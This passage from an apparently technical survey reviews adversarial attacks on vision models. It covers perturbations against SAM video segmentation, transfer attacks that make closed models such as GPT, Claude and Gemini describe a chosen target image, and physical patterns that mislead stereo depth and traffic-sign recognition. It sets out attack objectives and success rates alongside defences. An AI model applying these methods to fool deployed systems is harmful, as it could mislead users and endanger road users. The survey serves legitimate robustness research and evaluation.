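Neither version is universal. One computes a pattern for each video with a budget of 8/255, and the other alters only the first frame, with a budget of 4/255. The attacker also knows the user's prompt, which makes the task easier than UAP-SAM2's. In each cell below, the first number is the average overlap between predicted and correct boxes, which was 0.836 without an attack. The second counts only frames where the target is visible, and is the share of them in which the model tracked something that did not touch the target.

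| Losses used | One pattern per video | First frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the target | 0.631 / 2.8% | 0.497 / 0.8% |
| Also blur target and distractor features | 0.502 / 7.0% | 0.291 / 3.9% |
| Also move the mask to distractors | 0.420 / 10.8% | 0.076 / 9.3% |

Adding distraction thus makes the attack much more effective than suppression alone. The paper's title still overstates distraction's role, because the full attack made the target vanish more often than it moved the mask elsewhere. The model returned an empty mask in 15.8% of frames with a pattern for the whole video and in 65.7% with an altered first frame. Tracking the wrong object may still be the more dangerous error, because other software can detect an empty mask but can't easily detect a plausible mask on the wrong car.

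Altering one frame with half the budget did far more damage than altering all of them. An attacker can fit the change to that single image, and the model keeps the first frame in memory permanently. Zhou and colleagues had concluded from tests with DarkSAM that attacks based on the first frame have limited effect on SAM 2, but the newer result shows that the memory can also preserve an error made at the start. A universal pattern is less effective in this role. When Wang and colleagues applied theirs to the first frame of SAM 3 videos, precision in the remaining clean frames fell by only 4 points.

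### From one version to the next

Few tests compare SAM and SAM 2 under equal conditions. Long and colleagues ran their image attack on both with a budget of 16/255. It succeeded on 60.2%, 62.9% and 75.6% of images from three datasets with SAM, and on 32.8%, 34.4% and 36.9% with SAM 2. They designed the attack around SAM's features, so one designed for SAM 2 might narrow the gap.

Shen and colleagues computed separate AUV patterns for SAM 2.1 and SAM 3 and tested both with mask prompts. YouTube-VOS uses a closely related score instead of J&F.

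| Dataset | SAM 2.1 (Base+) | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DAVIS | 89.0 → 12.1 | 92.2 → 8.4 |
| YouTube-VOS | 88.0 → 19.2 | 89.7 → 14.0 |
| MOSEv1 | 73.6 → 23.2 | 78.4 → 21.1 |
| MOSEv2 | 46.0 → 26.5 | 60.3 → 24.6 |

SAM 3 scored higher before the attack and lower after it on all four datasets, so its better accuracy did not make it more robust to this attack. Most of the experiments with AUV used SAM 3, which may have favoured the attack on that model. The MOSEv2 figures deserve less weight because a 4/255 pattern reduced SAM 3's score to 21.0, while a stronger 10/255 pattern reduced it only to 24.6. Objects in that dataset often disappear from view, and an empty mask may then count as correct.

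Whether an attack carries over to a newer model depends on whether the attacker reuses the method or the finished pattern. Methods designed for SAM 2 work on SAM 3 when the attacker recomputes the pattern, as the results for UAP-SAM2 show. The comparisons on SAM 3 used recomputed patterns, so they don't show whether a finished SAM 2 pattern would work there. A finished pattern can still work after a smaller update. When Wang and colleagues applied their SAM 3 pattern unchanged to SAM 3.1, average precision fell from 45.8% to 13.7%, about the same proportional drop as on SAM 3. DistractAttack's perturbations also transferred between SAM 2.1 and four trackers built on it, but all five used the same SAM 2.1 weights.

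### Defences

Long and colleagues defended SAM by retraining it on adversarial images, changing only the 512 singular values of convolutional layers at the end of its encoder. On the VOC dataset, overlap under their own attack rose from 6.4% to 35.0%. Overlap on clean images with box prompts fell from 87.1% to 80.9% on VOC, and from 94.0% to 74.0% on SA-1B, SAM's original training set. They tested the defence on adversarial images made in advance, which is a weak test.

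Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted this defence to SAM 2.1 and recomputed DistractAttack against it. With a pattern for the whole video, the overlap rose from 0.420 to 0.515, less than a quarter of the way back to 0.836. With an altered first frame, it rose only from 0.076 to 0.129. Adding a second defence, which gives less weight to low-confidence memories, raised these figures to 0.532 and 0.133.

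Changing only the memory helped little against AUV. SAM 2.1's score under the attack rose from 12.1 to at most 18.2 when the model randomly dropped stored frames, and to 20.7 with SAMURAI, a tracker that selects memories by motion. Prompting with four clicks instead of one raised SAM 3's average overlap from 7.5% to 20.6% against AdvPCS, but even 16 clicks made no difference against AUV.

Wang and colleagues also tried discarding video masks that changed abruptly between frames. After an attack on the first frame, this filter reduced the loss of precision in later frames from 4.0 to 2.5 points. But it also lowered precision without any attack from 47.5% to 31.4%, well below the 43.5% that the attacked model reached without the filter. Retraining SAM 3's final layers on attacked images preserved its normal precision, but the original pattern still lowered it to 20.8%. A pattern recomputed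 against the retrained model did less damage than the original, lowering precision only to 32.3%, so the search that produced it was too weak to measure the defence.

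## Transfer tests on closed commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of GPT, Claude and Gemini secret, so an outside attacker cannot compute gradients for these models. The attacker can still compute an adversarial image on open encoders and submit it to the closed models, as Shahgir and colleagues did with six open models.

### How the test works

The attacker picks a source image $x$, such as a photograph of a dog, and a target image $x_t$, such as a kite on a beach. With open encoders $f_1,\dots,f_M$ as surrogates, the basic attack solves

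$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_t)\big)\Big].$$

A term is zero when that encoder's vector for the altered dog picture points in the same direction as its vector for the kite. The attacker then sends the altered picture to the closed model and asks for a description. As in the tests by Shahgir and colleagues, a judge, usually GPT-4o, compares this description with the same model's description of the target. Most studies count a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1 as success.

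The calculation that explained why tiny changes add up also helps to explain why this can work on an unknown model. Suppose that all entries of the closed model's gradient have the same size $g$, and that the surrogates predict the sign correctly for a share $p$ of the $d$ pixel values. The total effect of the change is then about

$$\varepsilon g d\,(2p-1).$$

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the surrogates get 51% of the signs right, the effect is about 3,011$\varepsilon g$, nearly eight times the 388$\varepsilon g$ that random noise of the same size typically achieves. At 60% agreement, the effect is 78 times that of noise. Real gradients are less regular than this, but the surrogates don't have to resemble the closed model closely. The attacker only needs agreement slightly better than chance across many pixels. Most of the progress since 2025 has come from finding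 directions that different encoders share.

### From M-Attack to IAU-FOA

M-Attack (2025) compares randomly cropped parts of the source and target images at each step, using three versions of CLIP, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact framing. FOA (2025) also compares smaller parts of the two images, because a single vector for the whole image leaves out much of the detail. M-Attack-v2 (2026) averages the gradient over several crops per step, since the gradient from one crop is noisy. MPCAttack (2026) adds DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B as surrogates because they were trained in other ways.

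Three more attacks followed in 2026. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) introduced FRA-Attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a vision-language model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced PRAF-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. In October, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) introduced IAU-FOA, an extension of FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*.

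All three groups attacked GPT-5.4 with a budget of 16/255, 1,000 image pairs and a threshold of 0.5, so the results on this model can be used to compare their attacks.

| Attack | Main addition | Success on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Random crops | 21.9–23.4% |
| FOA | Matching parts of the images | 27.3–29.6% |
| M-Attack-v2 | Averaging over several crops | 36.9–38.3% |
| MPCAttack | Surrogates trained in different ways | 38.3–39.0% |
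| FRA-Attack | Filtering by frequency | 44.5% |
| PRAF-Attack | Features from inside the encoders | 60.8% |
| IAU-FOA | Selective matching, changes of brightness and colour | 67.2% |

The ranges cover the results different groups got when they re-ran the older attacks. They are narrow, which is good evidence that the test is repeatable, although Xiaojun Jia is an author of two of the three papers. The success rate on one unchanged model tripled between M-Attack and IAU-FOA.

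FRA-Attack weakens the finest patterns in a surrogate's gradient, on the assumption that they are specific to that surrogate. Before each step, it splits the gradient into patterns of different fineness and multiplies each by $(1-r)^{1.5}$, where $r$ runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest. A pattern at $r = 0.5$ keeps 35% of its strength, and one at $r = 0.9$ keeps 3%. The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Removing the filter lowered the success rate from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash.

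PRAF-Attack gains more by comparing features from layers inside the encoders as well as their final output. It picks the layers whose gradients agree best with the combined gradient of all the surrogates, which directly searches for directions the surrogates share. In a test on 100 pairs and five models, average success fell from 81.4% to 62.8% without this step, and on GPT-5.4 it fell from 69% to 36%. The attack also starts with the target reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and sharpens it in two stages, which contributed only 3.8 percentage points. One image takes about 109 seconds on a single graphics card, so the attack needs little compute.

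### Selective matching in IAU-FOA

FOA and IAU-FOA divide each image's patch tokens into clusters of similar patches, ten in IAU-FOA, and match the clusters of the two images by optimal transport. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between source cluster $i$ and target cluster $j$, the strict version looks for weights $P_{ij}\ge 0$ that solve

$$\min_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}(1-S_{ij})\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1K,\quad\sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1K,$$

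where $K$ is the number of clusters. The weights then determine how much each pair of clusters contributes to the gradient.

The equal totals cause a problem when a cluster has no good match. Suppose each side has two clusters. Source cluster A has similarities of 0.7 and 0.2 with the two target clusters, and B has 0.3 and 0.1. The complete matching with the highest total similarity pairs A with the first target cluster and B with the second, which B hardly resembles. Half of the total weight goes to this poor match only because all of B's weight must be assigned.

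IAU-FOA replaces the strict totals with penalties. The penalty for each source cluster is proportional to that cluster's best similarity. In the example, the penalty strengths are 0.28 for A and 0.12 for B. With the smoothing that Jia and colleagues use, B gets about 17% of the total weight instead of half.

At each step, the attack also makes five copies of the altered image, at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the original brightness, and randomly shifts the colour balance of each. It then averages the gradients over these copies. In tests on 100 pairs and six commercial models, the complete attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Success fell to 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes and to 69.2% without cluster matching. Replacing selective matching with the strict kind lowered success by only 4.3 points, so most of the benefit of matching comes from matching clusters at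 all rather than from doing it selectively.

Jia and colleagues also prove a result about when matching should help an attack transfer. Suppose that every source cluster has one right partner, and that every wrong partner costs at least $\Delta$ more. Suppose too that strengthening a right match improves the closed model's alignment with the target at a rate $A$, while strengthening a wrong match worsens it at a rate $B$. If $\lambda$ is the amount of smoothing, the share $q$ of the weight on wrong matches satisfies

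$$q\le\frac{\lambda\ln K}{\Delta},$$

and the closed model's alignment improves at a rate of $A-(A+B)q$. With $\lambda=0.1$, $K=10$ and $\Delta=0.5$, at most 46% of the weight is on wrong matches, whereas spreading it evenly over all pairs would put 90% there. If $A=B=1$, even spreading gives a rate of −0.8 and optimal transport gives at least 0.08. Good matching can thus turn a step that moves the closed model away from the target into one that moves it slightly closer.

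The theorem assumes but does not prove that the surrogates and the closed model agree about which matches help. Nobody can check this without the closed model's gradients. The theorem also applies only to the strict version of the matching and a single small step, so it explains one part of the attack but not its success rate.

IAU-FOA's lead over the oldest attacks may be partly due to its surrogates. Jia and colleagues state that they gave nearly all attacks the same five surrogates, but in their test M-Attack succeeded on only 44.0% of pairs against InternVL3-78B, a large open model. That is close to the 43.1% that Wang and colleagues measured with M-Attack's original three surrogates, and well below the 66.1% they measured with all five. FOA and M-Attack-v2 show the same pattern. The comparison with MPCAttack is more reliable because MPCAttack uses the same five surrogates by design.

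### Results for GPT, Claude and Gemini

The main test of IAU-FOA took its source images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and its target images from COCO. All images were 224 by 224 pixels. The attack ran for 300 steps with a budget of 16/255, and the models had to describe each image in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o judged the results, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. The table gives success rates on 1,000 pairs per model.

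| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
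| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

IAU-FOA's success rate averaged 75.0% on the six models in the main comparison and 66.7% on the five that Jia and colleagues added in August 2026 (the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash). This drop is weak evidence that the newer models are more robust, because three of the five belong to the GPT family, on which every attack did worst.

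Comparisons within a model family are fairer. IAU-FOA's success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Opus 5. It rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The success rates of the other two attacks changed in the same direction in all three families, so the differences probably reflect the models rather than one particular attack. Chance could still explain part of the Gemini increase, which is only about twice the standard error.

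Newer versions of a model are not always harder to attack. PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% of pairs on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, and from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but it rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. A new version may use a different encoder or resize images differently. Either change could disrupt an existing attack without making the model more robust to an attack designed around that change.

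Attacks have also improved faster than the models. M-Attack-v2 succeeded on 45.4% of pairs with GPT-5.5, and IAU-FOA reached 61.4% on its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests do not cover GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't show whether attacks are still ahead on the newest models.

The attack does not depend on the target already resembling the source. On the six models in the main comparison, the CLIP similarity between the two original images averaged 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failed ones.

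### What counts as success

A success rate of 75% at a threshold of 0.5 can include inaccurate descriptions of the target. Under the judge's instructions, a rating of 1 means that the descriptions are nearly identical in meaning, 0.5 to 0.7 means that they have the same subject but differ in perspective or lack details, and 0.3 to 0.5 means that they share only a general theme. If the target shows a man flying a red kite on a beach, "a person holding a kite in a park" could pass.

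Yuan and colleagues reported FRA-Attack's results at four thresholds. "Thinking" marks versions that write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 72.9% | 46.1% | 28.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
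| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 79.7% | 51.0% | 34.8% | 4.6% |

The same altered images can therefore produce a reported figure of 94% or 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the threshold. Reasoning made little difference at any threshold. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack distorts the model's representation of the image before reasoning starts.

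The figures at 0.9 are hard to interpret because Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often two descriptions of the same photograph would be rated at 0.9. A model that describes a photograph twice will choose different words and details, so the judge might not always give the two descriptions that score. Yuan and colleagues also counted keywords, which doesn't require the descriptions to be nearly identical. In 100 pairs per model, the description of the altered image contained every keyword from the target's description 20% of the time for GPT-5.4, 21% for Gemini 3 Flash and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker can thus usually make a model describe the target's subject, but only sometimes its details.

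A stricter threshold can also change which attack looks best. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack leads FRA-Attack by 60.8% to 44.5% at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 it trails by 3.0% to 3.8%. The comparison is approximate because Wang and colleagues limited descriptions to 20 words while Yuan and colleagues set no limit, but it suggests that much of PRAF-Attack's advantage comes from conveying the general subject.

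A low threshold can count failures as successes. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, four older attacks, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack, succeeded on at most 11% of pairs on almost every model at a threshold of 0.3. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their measured success rate was 54% to 68%. At a threshold of 0.9 it was still 4% to 10%, about the same as FRA-Attack's 9.5%. Gemma probably gave similar replies to many different images, which the judge scored as agreement.

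### VISTA and the threshold of 0.3

The threshold matters most for the VISTA attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), which introduces it, counts ratings of 0.3 or more as success. VISTA first looks for the parts of the source image that a model's answers depend on. It covers 40 regions in turn with a grey square and asks the model to describe each version, then asks two further questions that suggest the target's content. It gives more of the perturbation budget to the regions that change the answers most when covered. The attack still follows the gradients of open surrogates.

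VISTA-Victim asks the closed model these questions, which takes 121 queries per image. VISTA-Proxy asks Qwen3-VL, an open model, instead and does not query the closed model until the final test. On 100 pairs per model, VISTA-Victim succeeded at the lower threshold on 97% with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a threshold of 0.5, these rates fell to 69%, 59% and 31%. VISTA-Proxy reached 93%, 81% and 64% at the lower threshold, so questioning the closed model added only four to six points.

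Most of VISTA's advantage over older attacks comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded on 9% of pairs on this model. Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% for M-Attack on the same model at the same threshold, which is more than VISTA achieved. The two groups may have submitted the images differently or used different M-Attack settings. Until someone explains the gap, VISTA's result on Claude is weak evidence that its search for important regions helps.

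On GPT-5, M-Attack succeeded on 96% of pairs and VISTA-Victim on 97%, a difference too small to be meaningful given the sample size. On a stricter measure, which required descriptions to match at least two of three target keywords, M-Attack succeeded 63% of the time and VISTA-Victim 39%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked their judge against people, which makes the low threshold easier to defend. Three annotators read 300 descriptions without knowing the judge's ratings and decided whether each matched the target. By majority vote, they accepted 77.7% of the descriptions. The judge accepted 79.3%, and its decisions agreed with theirs in 93.7% of cases. The annotators may have been generous about what counted as a match, but the result suggests that a threshold of 0.5 excludes some descriptions that people would consider successes.

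### Compression, blur and purification

Jia and colleagues also tried six treatments that a company could apply to every image before passing it to its model. Total-variation smoothing removes small fluctuations while preserving edges, and a median filter replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network, and DISCO uses a network trained to restore clean images. The table gives mean success rates on the six commercial models from the main comparison.

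| Treatment | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Four bits per colour value | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

These figures come from 100 pairs per model, so the 85.5% is not comparable with the 75.0% measured on 1,000 pairs. All three attacks did about ten points better on the smaller set, so its pairs seem to be easier. The rates after treatment would probably be lower on the full set too.

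JPEG compression offers little protection. DISCO, the best defence in the table, helps more, but a simple median filter does almost as well. IAU-FOA is nearly as effective after DISCO as M-Attack-v2 is with no defence, so less than a year of progress in attacks has roughly cancelled DISCO's benefit.

DiffPure, a purification method that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, cut PRAF-Attack's average success on four open models from 88.6% to 42.7%. JPEG compression cut it only to 70.1%. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on commercial models.

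A very light blur, with a standard deviation of half a pixel, reduced FRA-Attack's success rates to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, 22% on Gemini 3 Flash and 3% on GPT-5.4. After JPEG compression in the same test, the rates were 80%, 55% and 48%. The blur result is the most surprising because FRA-Attack is designed to suppress fine patterns in its gradients, which should have made it fairly resistant to blurring.

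None of these attacks was designed for the treatment it faced, so the success rates after treatment are lower limits on what an adaptive attack could achieve. The rates also count only descriptions that match the target. The model may still have described the source image wrongly when an attack failed by this measure, so a success rate of 58.7% does not mean that the other 41.3% of descriptions were correct.

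### Larger changes, small images and simple requests

Transfer attacks depend on the budget of 16/255, which is twice the usual one for out-of-distribution detectors and segmentation. Yuan and colleagues tested FRA-Attack at different budgets on 100 pairs with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With a budget of 8/255, VISTA-Victim reached 82% on GPT-5, but only at its lower threshold, and it reached at most 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

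At 16/255 the change is sometimes visible. Wang and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.2 decibels for PRAF-Attack's images, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 out of 255. That is nearly four times the change Pulfer and colleagues used to defeat DINOv2 when they had its weights. On smooth areas such as sky, a viewer who looks closely may notice a faint texture. This matters little if no person sees the image or if nobody has the original for comparison.

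All four studies used images of 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than an ordinary photograph. CLIP's smaller versions take images of this size, so the attacker can compute a change without resizing. A service may shrink a large photograph first, and a change computed for the large version would have to still work after the shrinking. Moderate changes of scale do not seem to be a serious obstacle. When Yuan and colleagues cropped altered images to 90% of their width and height and enlarged them again, FRA-Attack still succeeded on 83% of pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, 63% with Gemini 3 Flash and 59% with GPT-5.4.

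The tests also require little more than a description of the image. The wording of the request hardly matters, since VISTA-Proxy's success varied by at most three points on each model across four versions. But a user may ask how many people are in a picture or what a sign says, and the attack may affect those answers less than captions, as happened with PaliGemma.

Attacks may be harder to carry out with images that are mostly text. Wang and colleagues found that PRAF-Attack is less effective when the target contains dense text and the source has strong black-and-white patterns. Yuan and colleagues did not design FRA-Attack for screenshots or line drawings. The success rates for photographs of everyday scenes therefore don't show how easily an attacker could make a closed model misread an invoice or a web page.

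## Physical tests on vehicles, cameras and robots

Attackers can choose every pixel of an image they upload to a closed model, but a car or robot takes its own pictures, so they can only change the scene in front of its camera, for example with a printed pattern or projected light.

A pattern that makes one component fail, such as a depth network, may not make the car do anything wrong. Driving a complete car past the pattern on a closed course, or running a complete robot in a laboratory, gives better evidence. A documented attack on a machine in everyday use would be stronger still.

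### From pixel changes to visible patterns

Pixel changes of 8/255 are of little use in a physical attack because printing errors, shadows and camera noise can easily mask them. Most attackers therefore make a strong, visible change to a small part of the scene. The pattern must still work when distance, angle and light change, and after the camera has processed the image.

The usual method is to optimise over random transformations, known as expectation over transformation. Let $p$ be the pattern, $t$ a randomly drawn set of viewing conditions, and $A(x,p,t)$ the picture of scene $x$ with the pattern under those conditions. The attacker looks for

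$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(A(x,p,t))\big].$$

Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 10 from one of ten viewing angles and by nothing from the others, so its average is 1. Another raises the loss by 3 from every angle. The search selects the second pattern because its average is higher, even though the first has the larger peak. The result depends on how well the simulated conditions match real ones, and only a physical test can show that.

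Some attacks use light instead of print. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign caused a classifier to label it as 80. Another attack uses flickering light that looks normal to people but puts stripes in the camera's image. A third uses patches that show up only in a car's headlights at night. All three cause errors in sign recognition, but these errors do not show that a car would speed.

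Attacks in this literature are sometimes called "physical" even though nobody put a pattern in front of a camera. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 14 physical attacks on visual perception and names a driving simulator or a game engine among the test data for five of them.

### Repeated stripes and stereo depth

To measure the shift between its left and right images, a stereo system computes a matching cost $C(x,d)$ for each candidate shift $d$. The cost is low if the surroundings of pixel $x$ in one image look like those of the shifted pixel in the other. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

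$$C(x,d)\approx C(x,d+ns)\quad\text{for every whole number } n,$$

so several shifts match about equally well. In the earlier depth example, the distance in metres was 400 divided by the shift in pixels. A car at 10 metres then has a shift of 40. If stripes on the car repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 30 and 50 match just as well, and they correspond to 13.3 and 8 metres.

The University of Florida announced in September that this ambiguity affects both conventional stereo algorithms and AI models (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, algorithms and models. In one experiment, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then estimated that part of the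 patterned vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

The announcement omits the systems' names and the distance errors. It is also unclear whether a car actually braked or whether the error was only large enough to cause braking. The team used a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site, so the result is not purely digital, but the announcement alone is not clear evidence that a complete driving system failed.

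Rampazzi points out that the same error can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera sees a striped fence. For conventional algorithms, the team's fix recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong depth. For AI models, the team changed the model itself instead of adding training examples, because they wanted to remove the cause.

A repeated pattern alone does not always fool a stereo model. When *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern 7 metres away, the model estimated 7.1 metres. The edges of a patch have only one good match, and a network may use them to work out the distance of the area between them. *DepthVanish* therefore also optimised the intervals between the repeated elements. The Florida team says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, so the pattern and the stereo system, not just the size of the patch, probably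 explain the different results.

Other physical tests of stereo depth have measured a component rather than a driving system. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a ground vehicle with two cameras towards a pair of patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and collected about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle had no lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so they estimated the reference distances from the images. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object with a texture that blends it into the background in the estimated depth map. It also tests a full driving perception system, and reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning. A hidden obstacle may be more dangerous than one that seems too close, because nothing prompts the car to slow down.

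### Printed signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers computed the signs without access to the car's model. They tested only one car, so the result does not show how common the weakness was.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from leading US brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and computed each attack on two open detectors. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, open detector, car and sign. They drove each car past the sign three times at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in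 bright sunlight. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

| Sign | Combinations | Attack succeeded in all three runs | Attack failed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 25 mph speed limit | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had demonstrated it on a commercial vehicle.

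Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37% (both at 95% confidence). The low speed probably also made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because a slow car gets many more chances to recognise the sign. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour.

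### Memory in sign recognition

Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that some cars kept displaying a sign after it had disappeared. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every run, whereas ordinary object tracking drops a detection within about three seconds.

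With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign throughout only $0.9^{10}\approx35\%$ of the time. An attack that uses a fake sign needs only one detection. If the car has an independent 10% chance of detecting the fake sign at each of ten moments, the attack succeeds $1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%$ of the time.

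Earlier studies averaged over camera frames, which can greatly overstate how well a hiding attack works. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. The car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled had a memory. Differences between the cars' detectors and the open detectors must also matter. The road test also covered only hiding attacks, so its 6.67% success rate is a poor guide to the danger from fake signs, which memory increases.

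### Tracking, sensor fusion and planning

A driving system usually tracks detected objects over time and plans a route, and it may combine several sensors. Each of these steps could correct a detection error or pass it on. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined three attacks on four object detectors together with tracking, planning and control, using measures such as the collision rate. It identified limitations that kept the earlier attacks from strongly affecting the whole system.

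The same study then proposed SysAdv, an attack designed to account for the rest of the driving system. The study's analysis of failed attacks is therefore better evidence that the older attacks are weak than that driving systems are safe. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test SysAdv on their cars, because nobody had shown that it transfers between models in the physical world.

Sensor fusion should help against a printed pattern, since changing a surface's colour has little effect on the distance lidar measures. But an attacker can target both sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that adds false lidar readings consistent with the camera image, so comparing the sensors reveals no conflict. Its inventors tested it on lidar-only models and on five models that combine lidar with cameras. Other researchers placed 3D-printed objects in the scene to mislead both sensors at once.

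Automated lane centring has less opportunity to correct an error because it steers according to the position of the lane, so a false lane estimate quickly becomes a wrong steering command. Gupta and Passerone describe a road patch resembling ordinary dirt that shifted the estimated lane to the left and made the vehicle steer left. According to Li and colleagues, this attack was tested on driving recordings and in a simulator.

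Errors in perception can grow or be cancelled in the later stages of a machine, depending on what those stages do with them. Li and colleagues argue that the errors spread and grow, but the sign tests show that a single correct detection can cancel many missed ones. Testing the detector alone therefore can't show which will happen.

### Robots steered by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs a robot's movements. One network performs most of the tasks that a car divides between separate detection and planning programs, so an error in interpreting the images can directly affect how the robot moves. Later images show the result of the wrong movement, and the robot may then correct it or drift further off course.

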